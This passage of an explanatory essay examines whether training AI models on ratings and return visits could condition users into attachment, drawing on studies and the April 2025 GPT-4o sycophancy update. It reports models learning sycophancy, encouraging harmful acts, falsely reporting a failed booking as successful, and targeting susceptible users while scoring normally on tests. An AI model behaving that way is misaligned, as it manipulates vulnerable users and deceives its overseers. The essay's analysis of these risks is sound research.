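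Kleinert and colleagues also excluded people who had mental health problems or were in treatment. The same rule would protect the people most likely to be harmed, but it would also leave out many of the people who prompt the concern, so the results might understate the risk to them. Researchers could begin with people at low risk and include others only if the first study caused no lasting distress.

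The choice of practical tasks is partly ethical. Among participants in the ChatGPT trial who discussed personal matters every day, the share who would choose a human for such conversations fell from 82.6% to 72.3%, but it hardly changed among those who discussed other things. Practical tasks and mild stress would therefore carry less risk, but they would make a strong bond less likely. If the experiment found that pairing increased liking but not attachment, the result might not hold for someone who turns to Robin the night before a scan.

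## Would training for engagement teach an assistant to condition its users?

A company could produce an assistant that conditions its users without running an experiment or knowing any psychology. Replies differ by chance, users respond better to some than to others, and training makes the successful ones more common. Whether this leads to conditioning depends on how the company measures success. Training on ratings of single replies mostly rewards whatever is pleasant straight away, while training on return visits can also reward an assistant for slowly changing how its users feel. Companies have used both measures, but nobody has shown that a model learned to condition people as a result.

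### How a habit could arise by chance

Robin's replies to the same frightened message vary because their wording is partly random. Suppose that one in ten ends with a line such as "I'm glad I was here for you tonight", which ties the user's relief to Robin. Robin can produce such lines without being instructed to, because people say similar things to each other in the text the model was trained on. Suppose also that users slightly prefer these endings and that the reward model has learned this preference.

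When Han and colleagues trained Meta's assistant on heart reactions, the model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one the reward model scored highest. If 10% of replies have Robin's ending and the reward model always scores those replies higher, the winner lacks the ending only when all four replies do. That happens about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so 34% of winners have the ending. If the model copies the winners exactly, the next round raises this to 81% (1 − 0.66⁴), and the one after that to more than 99%. Real training is slower, because many other things affect a reply's score and developers penalise the model for drifting far from where it started, but the ending can still spread without anyone planning to make users fond of Robin.

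The ending spreads because users like it when they read it. If it also makes them fonder of Robin over the next month, that doesn't affect the ending's score. Intention can be hard to establish in such cases. In *Emotional Reliance on AI*, Cheong, Chen and colleagues asked thirteen researchers which causes of reliance on chatbots were deliberate and which were by-products. The researchers put engagement maximisation near the boundary between the two, because companies may pursue it on purpose but it can also result from trying to make a model helpful and coherent.

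### Ratings, return visits and later judgement

Suppose a company has to choose between two versions of Robin. The plain version calms the user and suggests something to do in the morning. The signature version gives the same advice but always adds a line about Robin being there for her. This time, suppose users find the line slightly cloying, so they rate their first chat with the signature version 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the plain one. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

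A user of the plain version has a 20% chance of opening the app on any evening, which comes to six visits in thirty days. With the signature version, each visit strengthens an association, V, according to the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with the same values as before (αβ = 0.2 and λ = 1). Her chance of opening the app is

0.2 + 0.3 × V.

This starts at 20%, rises to 26% after one visit and 35% after three, and can't exceed 50%. She averages about 10.5 visits in thirty days. The company then asks users whether their time with Robin was good for them. Fewer users of the signature version say yes, because they would rather have spent some of the extra evenings asleep or with friends.

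| What the company measures | Plain version | Signature version | Version it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating after one chat | 4.3 | 4.2 | Plain |
| Visits in thirty days | 6 | 10.5 | Signature |
| Users who later say the time was good for them | 75% | 60% | Plain |

Of the three measures, only return visits reward the company for conditioning the user. If she never formed the association, V would stay at 0 and her visits to the signature version would fall from 10.5 to 6, so that version's whole advantage in visits came from the change in her. Her rating of the first chat would be the same, because she gave it before the association could form. Her later judgement of the signature version would improve, because the evenings she regretted would never have happened.

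Other numbers could change this result. If users liked the signature line from the start, training on ratings would select the same version as training on return visits, and the conditioning would be a side effect that nobody had rewarded. A user who has grown fond of Robin might also judge the month too kindly, and then training on her later judgement would reward the change too. Return visits can also be a good sign, since people come back to an assistant that gives better advice.

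### Chai's companions in 2023

The companion app Chai is an early example of a company openly optimising for engagement. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They used GPT-J, a language model far weaker than today's, and labelled millions of the app's replies by what users did next, including whether they kept talking and whether they pressed the button for a new reply. They then trained a reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message and sent the one the reward model scored highest, so the researchers didn't have to retrain the chatbot.

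They gave each version to a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared it with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) similarly reports that users who had the longest conversations with Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, tended to have fewer conversations. A company may therefore end up with a different assistant if it maximises time per chat than if it maximises return visits.

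Chai's advantage in retention grew over the thirty days, as we would expect if users were slowly becoming attached. But a constant daily difference would also make the gap grow. A version that keeps 91% of its users each day has 39% more left after thirty days than one that keeps 90%, even if nobody's feelings change. Engagement also depends on things unrelated to attachment. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

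A reward model that predicts whether users will keep talking gives higher scores to anything that tends to come before a long conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This doesn't show that romance prolonged the conversations, because people who are already absorbed may be more likely to express romantic interest. But a reward model learns from correlations, so it would probably score romantic replies highly either way.

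### Hearts and goodbyes

Training on users' approval can also make an assistant end conversations sooner. Han and colleagues chose to train on heart reactions partly because they predict retention. Users whose first-day reactions included a ten-percentage-point larger share of hearts had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. In the version that gave hearts the most weight, the share of replies that received one rose by 28%, to about 0.128%. The model's tone became bubblier, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship.

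However, this version also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.72% before, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to a greeting. This is the opposite of the pleas to stay that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Han and colleagues suspected that the goodbyes might reduce engagement in the long run. Satisfied users may both give hearts and return, so hearts can predict that users will return even if training a model to earn hearts is not a good way to bring them back. The researchers propose using retention and trust as signals in future work, which would bring training closer to the measure that rewards conditioning.

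### Training on simulated approval

A model trained on user approval can learn to encourage harmful behavior and to deceive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In therapy conversations, some of these users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. Although the model had already had safety training, it learned to encourage them within a few rounds. In another task, it learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded.

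The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible to this kind of encouragement. The model still learned to give it to them, while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. It could do this because users' messages contained clues about who was susceptible. When a model can distinguish between users, encouraging a few of them doesn't lower its ratings from the rest, so training can reward the behaviour however small the group is. The model scored about the same on standard sycophancy tests as it had before training.

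The same could happen with attachment. Lonely people may get the most relief from Robin, and many of them mention their loneliness early on. Training could therefore teach Robin to use its signature line mainly with them, and the average user would not notice. Current models already treat emotional users somewhat differently. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), which used posts from two Reddit forums, found that emotional context made models more sycophantic. The paper describes this as a strategic adjustment to sustain engagement, but models could also have learned to agree with upset people from ordinary human writing or from raters who reward sympathy.

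Recognising flattery may not stop users from rewarding it. In focus groups for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), participants who could spot obvious sycophancy still felt drawn to it. If they also rate flattering replies highly, training on their ratings will still reinforce flattery.

The simulations by Williams and colleagues are weaker evidence about slow conditioning. A language model played the users, and training covered only one or two replies per conversation. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. But one of their tasks rewards a change in the user. The simulated users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who try it enjoy it and give higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks and talk users into it. The researchers admit this setup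 is unrealistic, but it shows that a model can learn to change a user to earn a later reward, at least when the reward comes soon.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act on impulse. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

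Users' behaviour also influenced which version OpenAI released. The company had tested the update on a small number of users, looking at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies and their "usage patterns". For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Four of them said that one candidate, which the company called HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to validate people and to keep them talking, but the company released it anyway.

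This is the best evidence that return rates can help a company choose a sycophantic assistant, but it doesn't show that HH conditioned anyone. The testers may have returned because they enjoyed the flattery, or because HH was better in other ways, since the update also changed memory and added fresher data. Many users complained as soon as the update came out. They may have been less typical than the testers, but their reaction suggests that people can like an assistant in a trial without approving of it on reflection.

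OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' preferences well before this update. ChatGPT showed people two replies and asked which they preferred, and it did so millions of times a day, according to Schechner and colleagues of the Wall Street Journal. Early versions trained heavily on these choices were not much better at science or reasoning, but they did very well on LM Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous models. This kind of training also increased the number of daily users, and one person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that relying too much on users' preferences could make the model unsafe.

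Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day shortly before OpenAI retired it in February 2026. Some said they felt loved by it. Training on preferences may have contributed to their attachment, but they were the few who had stayed with an old model, so their feelings are weak evidence of how such training affects a typical user.

### Does training on short conversations prevent conditioning?

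Short-term ratings can encourage flattery. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for users' well-being, notes that validating replies tend to score well even when they reinforce a delusion. Slow conditioning is harder to reward this way. If Robin's signature line tonight makes a user open the app next week, the visit comes too late to affect tonight's score. First impressions can also mislead, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where the warm models' early appeal faded.

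When a user chooses between two replies, her fondness for Robin cancels out, because only the difference between the two scores matters. If her fondness adds the same amount, f, to both, then

(r(A) + f) − (r(B) + f) = r(A) − r(B).

Someone who adores Robin therefore gives no extra credit to the style that made her adore it.

Training on individual ratings is less protective. Suppose one group of users has had the signature version for weeks and another the plain version. If the signature group has become fonder of Robin, it may give more thumbs-up ratings to everything Robin writes. A reward model trained on both groups' ratings could then learn to favour the signature style, partly because earlier exposure to it had made users fonder of Robin.

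*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated a similar effect with simple computer programs. At each step, a program could cooperate or defect. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately but earned it a whole point at the next step. The researchers designed the programs to learn only from immediate rewards, so they should have learned to defect. But with one common learning method, three of five programs kept cooperating. A program usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the reward for cooperating the step before, and the learning method credited that reward to the current action.

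Choosing between whole models creates a stronger incentive. Krueger and colleagues also trained groups of programs side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best. Cooperation often took over, even with learning methods that had led to defection on their own, because the programs that happened to cooperate scored higher and were copied more often. In a toy news recommender, the same kind of selection made users' interests change faster. The researchers had built the simulation so that interests could change, so the result doesn't show how easily real people change.

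A company that chooses models by retention does something similar. It may train each version of Robin only on single chats and still release the one whose users have become most attached. The test need not last a month. In the example, users have a 26% chance of returning the next evening to the signature version and a 20% chance of returning to the plain one. Over a week, they make about 1.65 visits to the signature version and 1.4 to the plain one. The developers of Ash, the mental-health chatbot, compare versions by next-day return, and Meta has tested its characters for seven days at a time.

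Such tests can also detect very small effects. By the earlier formula, n ≈ 16 / d², a company that gives each version to a million users can reliably detect an effect of d = 0.004, one-fiftieth of the 0.2 that the proposed experiment with Robin and Wren would look for. For a version with a 20% return rate, that is a difference of 0.16 percentage points. Conditioning too weak for psychologists to measure could therefore still influence which model a company releases, although the test wouldn't show why more people came back.

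On the other hand, companies don't make many such choices. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. Choosing one of eight versions provides at most three bits of information, which is far too little to build an elaborate strategy for winning people's affection. It can only favour a tendency that one of the versions already has. However, OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately before combining them, and each test is another chance for the company to keep a habit that brings people back.

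Developers are also starting to train models on longer interactions. *DynSess* (2026) evaluates and optimises role-playing characters over whole conversations with a simulated user, and *MIMESIS* (2026) uses simulated conversations to train agents on complete tasks. Neither method rewards a return visit, and a simulated user who starts each conversation afresh can't become attached over several weeks. But a developer could simulate a returning user, or borrow methods from recommender systems. Pinterest found that people return sooner after longer sessions. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) therefore uses what people do later in the same session as a substitute for long-term value when rewarding recommendations. A chatbot trained this way might learn to bring people back without its developers waiting a month for the results.

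### Do developers optimise for engagement?

A company that doesn't try to keep people talking can still favour conditioning if it judges success by how often they return. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do. It adds that OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits often do show that, but they can also result from conditioning. In the example, the signature version wins because people open it more often, even if every chat is short.

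OpenAI has commercial reasons to care about return visits. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT announced a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo with the goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red", according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). His memo called for "better use of user signals". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and still has a problem with subscribers leaving. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* cites record numbers of daily and weekly users as signs of growth and describes advertising as a source of income, which gives the company more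 reason to want frequent visits.

Companies also have incentives not to maximize engagement. When a subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, each extra message she sends adds to the company's costs but not its revenue. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) advises businesses to judge AI by the work it completes, not by how many people use it. However, this advice is for companies that buy AI, and it doesn't show how OpenAI chooses which version of ChatGPT to release to the public.

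Morgan and Ackerman go further and argue that the model aims to keep people talking, even when they have what they came for. Commercial pressure can't establish this, because it shows only what a company might want. The model's behaviour depends on what the company actually rewarded. Han and colleagues' assistant, for example, learned to say goodbye.

OpenAI's decisions are mixed evidence. GPT-5 pushed back against delusions more than GPT-4o had, but after users complained that GPT-5 was cold, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. According to the "Code Orange" message, the safer model wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI says it has since limited how much user feedback influences training and that it balances this feedback with expert review.

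After the April 2025 update, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised to give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". This could mean asking people later whether ChatGPT had been good for them, or counting how many came back. In the example, these two measures select opposite versions of Robin.

To verify what a company optimises for, outsiders would need to see which signals it used as rewards and how much weight each one had. They would also need the results for the versions it rejected, because a company can leave retention out of training and still use it to choose which version to release. The most informative cases would be those where one version brought more people back but users of another more often said later that it had been good for them. If the company usually released the version with more return visits, its statement that it doesn't optimise for time spent would offer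 little reassurance.

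## How can conditioning be detected in a model and its users?

People outside a company rarely learn what it rewarded when training its assistant, but they can study what the assistant writes and what happens to its users. They first need to decide which kind of conditioning matters, because patients also come to associate a kind nurse with relief, and that is no reason for the nurse to be less kind.

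### When is warmth manipulative?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories of manipulation into three groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. Conditioning is a common example of bypassing reason, although popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate how well it works. Taken literally, the bypassing theory leaves out guilt trips, which can work on people who are fully aware of them. If the theory covers every influence that isn't an argument, it counts dressing up for a date and Robin's gentle tone as manipulation.

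A company could reply that every assistant must have some tone, and that any tone will affect how people feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar defence of "nudges", which are subtle changes in how doctors or governments present a choice. It also describes the objection that the unavoidability of some influence doesn't justify every deliberate use of it. For example, passengers on a packed subway train can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man to shove a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

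These theories suggest three criteria for judging which kinds of warmth are acceptable, though they don't settle the question. The criteria are whether the warmth depends on what is good for the user or on what keeps her using the model, whether she would endorse the influence if someone explained it to her, and whether the bond benefits her.

Training on return visits is a worry if we judge warmth by whose good it serves. The reward is the same whether the woman comes back because Robin helped her or because Robin made it unpleasant to leave. Klenk's definition of manipulation in *(Online) Manipulation* seems to cover this. A manipulator, on this definition, wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons they have for doing so. Klenk first called this carelessness, but *Rethinking Manipulation* calls it "indifference",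 because "careless" made manipulators sound lazy when many of them plan with great care.

Researchers can observe what a model's warmth responds to without settling whether the model can care about anything. On the night before the scan, Robin's kindness serves both the woman and the company, so it doesn't show whose interests it follows. Those interests differ when she says she would rather ring her sister. If Robin responds to that as warmly as it does to another question, its warmth follows her good. Failing this test is a reason for concern but doesn't prove wrongdoing. Klenk himself suspects that careless influence is often permissible, as when parents deal with small children.

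The criterion of endorsement comes from a popular view, which Klenk rejects, that manipulation is always hidden. In his example, a marketing expert who is nearly thirty sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. If manipulation had to be hidden, it would end as soon as she worked it out, and people who failed to work it out would seem partly to blame. Endorsement avoids this problem because a user can understand an influence and still reject it. However, a user who adores Robin may approve of whatever made her adore it, so researchers should also ask people who haven't used the assistant yet.

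It is hard to judge whether users benefit from a bond, even with a full record of their conversations. In Nguyen and colleagues' study of companion users, one woman told her companion that it had helped keep her alive, and it encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. She also felt guilty for not spending enough time with it. A bond can also be acceptable without being useful, as when people love a football team that mostly disappoints them.

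| Case | Does the warmth follow her good? | Would she endorse it? | Does it benefit her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin calms her before a scan | Yes | Probably | Yes, at least that night |
| Robin is warmer on days when she exercises, because she asked it to be | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Robin praises every business plan | No | Probably not | Only until the plan fails |
| Robin sounds hurt when she goes out with friends | No | No | No |

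The exercise case is deliberate conditioning, and nothing seems wrong with it. Conditioning is harmful when the warmth follows use at the expense of the user's good and she would reject the conditioning if she understood it. Any benefit to her reduces the harm but doesn't excuse it.

### The debate over drug advertisements

Bioethicists debating television advertisements for prescription drugs have already argued about whether conditioning people is wrong. In *Feeling Is Believing*, Biegler and Vargas (2016) told 373 Americans that they were testing a public service announcement about flu. A voice read out fifteen statements, some about an invented drug called Fluvent. With each statement, a picture of the Fluvent box appeared below another image. The other images were pleasant for a third of the participants (baby cheetahs, a chocolate bar), neutral for a third (rubber bands, a rolling pin),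 and unpleasant for the rest (a mutilated seal, a plane crash).

| Images shown with Fluvent | Feelings about it (1 to 7) | Belief that it is safe, effective and beneficial (1 to 7) | Likely to ask a doctor for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 4.83 | 5.45 | 65% |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 5.19 | 56% |
| Unpleasant | 4.33 | 4.97 | 47% |

Biegler and Vargas argue that a patient's choice is autonomous only if she has justified beliefs about the drug, meaning beliefs formed by a reliable method. Pictures of baby cheetahs provide no evidence about a flu drug, so a belief they produce about it is unjustified, even if it happens to be true.

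The experiment supports this argument less well than it seems. Pleasant images did not differ significantly from neutral ones on any of the three measures, and about half the gap between the top and bottom rows came from the unpleasant images, which no drug company would use in an advertisement. Biegler and Vargas also concede that the effect may look small, at about d = 0.4 for feelings and beliefs.

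Robin differs from the cheetahs because its comfort is part of what it offers. If Robin calms the woman on most nights, she has good evidence that it is calming, but not that it is right about the risks of the scan. The Fluvent experiment suggests that good feelings can spread to beliefs of that kind. Praise that Robin would give to any plan is more like the cheetahs, because it is pleasant but gives no information about the plan or Robin's judgement.

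Explaining the influence may not remove it, as in the experiment on irrelevant pairings. Biegler and Vargas describe a study in which Sweldens and colleagues told people to ignore the pleasant pictures shown with some Belgian beers, but this only slightly reduced the conditioning. A user who says she rejects Robin's flattery may therefore still be affected by it, so her answer is evidence only of whether she objects to it.

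### Benchmarks that score single replies

Most tests of models involve sending them prompts and scoring the replies. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested for six "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer people against their own intentions. They wrote prompts by hand to provoke each pattern and had language models write more in the same style, 660 in total. Fourteen models answered each prompt once. Three of those models also scored the replies, and experts in dark patterns checked samples of the scores.

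The judges found "user retention" in 77% of replies on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Sycophancy was much rarer, at 13%. The models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants. The label "user retention" is also misleading, because the judges were looking for attempts to build a friendship, especially ones that misrepresented what the chatbot is. Nobody measured whether such replies retained any users. Kran and colleagues also describe some models as "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but replies alone don't reveal what a developer intended.

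For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) searched a ChatGPT forum on Reddit for posts containing the word "companion", picked 53 detailed ones out of 698, and identified recurring themes such as grief, loneliness and giving the AI a name. Three language models then each wrote four prompts for each of 31 themes, and 368 prompts remained after the researchers dropped four poor ones. In one, a grateful user tells the model, "you're the only one who truly understands me".

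Four models answered each prompt once, and a fifth, Qwen-3, graded the answers for two kinds of traits. Some encourage companionship, such as flattery, claims to have human feelings and attempts to prolong the conversation. Others maintain boundaries, such as suggesting that the user talk to other people. All four models encouraged companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Gemma-3 did so most and Phi-4 least.

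The ranking changed with the subject. Claude 4 Sonnet was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship. But when users revealed a vulnerability such as depression, Claude and Gemma-3 maintained the fewest boundaries, while o3-mini maintained more. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken just when users need them most, but that pattern fits Claude and Gemma better than the other two models.

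A high score for companionship isn't necessarily bad. Follow-up questions count as a way of retaining users, so Robin would lose marks for asking how the scan went. Setting boundaries can also hurt users. Nguyen and colleagues describe a woman who, when her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. Both benchmarks usefully measure how a model responds to people who want a bond, but a kind assistant and a manipulative one could get the same score.

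### What single replies miss

A benchmark that scores one reply at a time can't detect harm that comes from repetition. "I'm always here to listen" is a reasonable thing for a chatbot named Robin to write once. Writing it every night for a year to someone who keeps cancelling plans with friends may do harm, even though no single reply would look wrong. Such a benchmark also can't measure how regularly comfort appears with Robin's name, or whether the user has changed.

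Nguyen and colleagues tried to detect reliance in whole conversations. Drawing on earlier research, they listed 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 harms. Three to five people read each of the 114 donated conversations and labelled every message, and a label counted only if a majority agreed on it. About 10% of users' messages showed at least one of the 14 behaviours, and five conversations contained 61% of those messages.

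The researchers then tested whether three open language models could find the same behaviours. They ran the models on their own machines to avoid sending intimate conversations to an outside company. They gave each model a message with up to five messages before and after it. They scored the models with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged messages that show the behaviour) and recall (the share of real cases that the model flags).

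| Behaviour | Messages showing it | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the AI judge the user's feelings or relationships | 87 | 0.93 |
| Seeking comfort from the AI | 178 | 0.78 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 0.70 |
| Saying there is no need to talk to other people | 5 | 0 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 0 |

Twelve of the 14 behaviours met the researchers' standard. The two that failed are among the closest to dependence, but they had only six examples between them, so they were almost certain to fail. The data were also poorly suited to showing compulsive return, because only 63 participants had usable timestamps and half of those histories covered about two and a half hours or less.

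The scores would also be lower in real use. To compare the behaviours fairly, Nguyen and colleagues tested the models on sets with one real case for every four other messages. In the full collection, users sought comfort from the AI in only 178 of 12,726 messages, or about one in 71. If precision and recall for this behaviour were both 0.78, a detector tested on 100 real cases and 400 other messages would find 78 of the real cases and wrongly flag 22 of the others, a false-alarm rate of 5.5%. At the same rates, it would find about 139 real cases in the full collection and wrongly flag about 690 other messages, so only 17% of its flags would be right. The 17% figure is probably too low, because the researchers deliberately made half of the other messages in the test sets hard to classify. If the false-alarm rate were half as high, 29% of the flags would be right.

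Developers can search far more conversations than researchers can. OpenAI, for example, estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. However, a count of attached users doesn't show whether ChatGPT encouraged the attachment. A developer would also need to report how the model replied to those users and how those replies changed between versions.

Simulated conversations could cover longer periods without putting anyone at risk. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is building simulated users to study how different AI behaviours might contribute to unhealthy attachment. The team hopes that developers will eventually use such simulations to test chatbots before release. It is also reading court documents from cases of alleged harm, because most conversations with chatbots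 are private. These cases show how things went wrong for a few people, which may help in designing the simulated users, but they are a poor guide to what usually happens. A simulated user also becomes attached only in the way its designers expect, so simulations can show how a model affects such a user but not that real people would respond the same way.

### Tests aimed at conditioning

Testing for conditioning requires situations in which what is good for the user conflicts with keeping her in the conversation. The audit of manipulative farewells in companion apps studied one such situation, when users say goodbye. Researchers could extend it by writing several hundred conversations with Robin and giving each one four endings. In one ending, the user asks another question. In the others, she says she is going to bed, ringing her sister, or switching to a rival assistant. Raters would score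 how warm Robin's reply is and, separately, whether it makes leaving easier or harder.

Some extra warmth at a goodbye is normal, because people also tell each other to sleep well. Comparing Robin's responses to different goodbyes is more informative. Its warmth doesn't depend on the risk of losing her if it is equally gracious about bed, the sister and the rival, but probably does if it becomes tender only when she mentions the rival.

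The researchers need a similar test for praise, in which they vary the quality of the user's work independently of how likely she is to leave. They could give Robin strong and weak business plans, with some of each coming from users who mention that they may cancel their subscription. The table shows invented average ratings, from 0 to 10, of how much Robin praises the plans.

| | Regular user | User who may cancel |
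|---|---|---|
| Strong plan | 8 | 9 |
| Weak plan | 4 | 7 |

Strong plans get (8 + 9)/2 − (4 + 7)/2 = 3 points more praise than weak ones, so Robin's praise depends partly on merit. But users who may cancel get (9 + 7)/2 − (8 + 4)/2 = 2 points more than regular users for the same plans. The increase is larger for weak plans (3 points) than for strong ones (1 point), which is worse than the reverse because people with weak plans most need an honest opinion.

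A model may be gentler with users who threaten to cancel simply because they sound unhappy, which would be reasonable. To rule this out, the researchers should add users who sound equally unhappy about something else, such as a cold. They should also write a version of each prompt in which the user mentions being lonely, because an average over ordinary prompts would miss a model that manipulates only susceptible users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained.

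Developers could learn more by repeating these tests on checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Suppose the extra praise for users who may cancel grows from half a point at the first checkpoint to two points at the last. This alone wouldn't show that rewards based on users' approval or return visits caused the increase, because a model also gets better at noticing users' moods during training. The developers would need a second training run that was identical except that it left out those rewards. If the extra praise stayed at half a point in that run, the rewards would be the likely cause of the increase in the first.

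If developers test twenty checkpoints separately at the usual 5% significance level, about one would look suspicious by chance. A single test for a trend across all of them avoids this. Developers should also run the tests on the versions they decided not to release.

### Measuring users over time

The tests above could show that an assistant behaves as if it were trying to condition people, but only data from users can show whether it succeeds. Liking, wanting and reliance can change separately, so each needs its own measure.

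To measure liking, researchers could ask people to rate Robin's name and icon before a session starts, when the appeal of the last conversation has partly faded. Rating something repeatedly may weaken a conditioned preference, so a different random group should answer each week. Behaviour is a better measure of wanting than ratings are. One possible sign is how often people open the app and close it without typing anything, which suggests that they were responding to the icon and had nothing to ask. To measure reliance, researchers could ask people whether they have tried and failed to cut down, and what they have given up for the app.

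The Fluvent experiment suggests measuring users' beliefs too. Researchers could ask users how often Robin is right about, say, tax law, and compare their answers with its accuracy. If people who get a lot of comfort from Robin overestimate its knowledge of tax law more than other users do, their good feelings about Robin may have raised their trust in it on an unrelated subject. But they may simply be more trusting people, so the comparison would be more convincing if the researchers assigned Robin's warmth at random.

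Usage logs don't rely on users to remember or admit their behavior, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining them with self-reports to detect compulsive use. But logs are easy to misread. A man who opens Robin at three every morning may be unable to stop, or he may work nights. A sudden increase in use could come from growing dependence or an approaching exam.

Researchers could learn more from a break in use. They could ask volunteers to stop using Robin for a week, chosen at random from the next two months, and to record their mood, any urge to open the app and what they did instead. Another group would give up a different app that they use just as much, to account for the annoyance of losing any useful tool. A volunteer who wants to stay away but goes back on the second day and regrets it may be dependent on Robin, while one who misses it on the first evening and then rings a friend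 probably is not.

The break is also a good time to ask whether users endorse Robin's influence, since Robin isn't there to comfort or flatter them. The researchers shouldn't expect the break to make users less fond of Robin, because on the Rescorla-Wagner rule the association doesn't weaken while the icon is out of sight. They should leave out anyone who relies on the assistant in a crisis.

### False alarms and privacy

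Harmful attachment seems to be rare, so even an accurate detector would mostly flag the wrong people. If 0.15% of a million weekly users were worryingly attached, that would be 1,500 people. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the other users would flag 1,350 people correctly and 19,970 wrongly, so only about one flag in sixteen would be right.

A second check on the flagged users would help. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave 1,215 correct flags and about 400 wrong ones, so three-quarters would be right. But real mistakes are seldom unrelated, because a user who writes dramatically or acts out a love story may mislead both checks. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 role-play conversations by hand before they began, but a company with millions of users couldn't do that.

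A false alarm can do harm if it leads the company to interrupt a relationship the user finds supportive. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one. They also warn that monitoring can turn into surveillance. The conversations may describe partners and relatives who never agreed to be monitored, and a company could use a list of users who are becoming attached to Robin to increase their engagement as well as to protect them.

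Comparing two versions of an assistant avoids some of these problems, because the detector makes similar mistakes with both. Suppose 0.15% of users become worryingly attached to the plain version of Robin and 0.30% to the version that always mentions being there for them. The same detector would flag about 2.13% of the first group and 2.26% of the second. Most of the flags would still be wrong, but by the earlier formula, about 200,000 users of each version would be enough to detect the difference reliably. The company would need only the two totals, so it could delete the individual flags after counting them.

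## What could prevent it?

If versions of Robin differ in how many users they leave worryingly attached, the company can release the one that affects fewer. Developers can also change what they reward in training or how they design the app, and governments can require them to. Researchers have tested few of these measures properly. Some of the most popular, such as reminding users that they are talking to a machine, would probably do little to reduce conditioning.

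### Changing the reward

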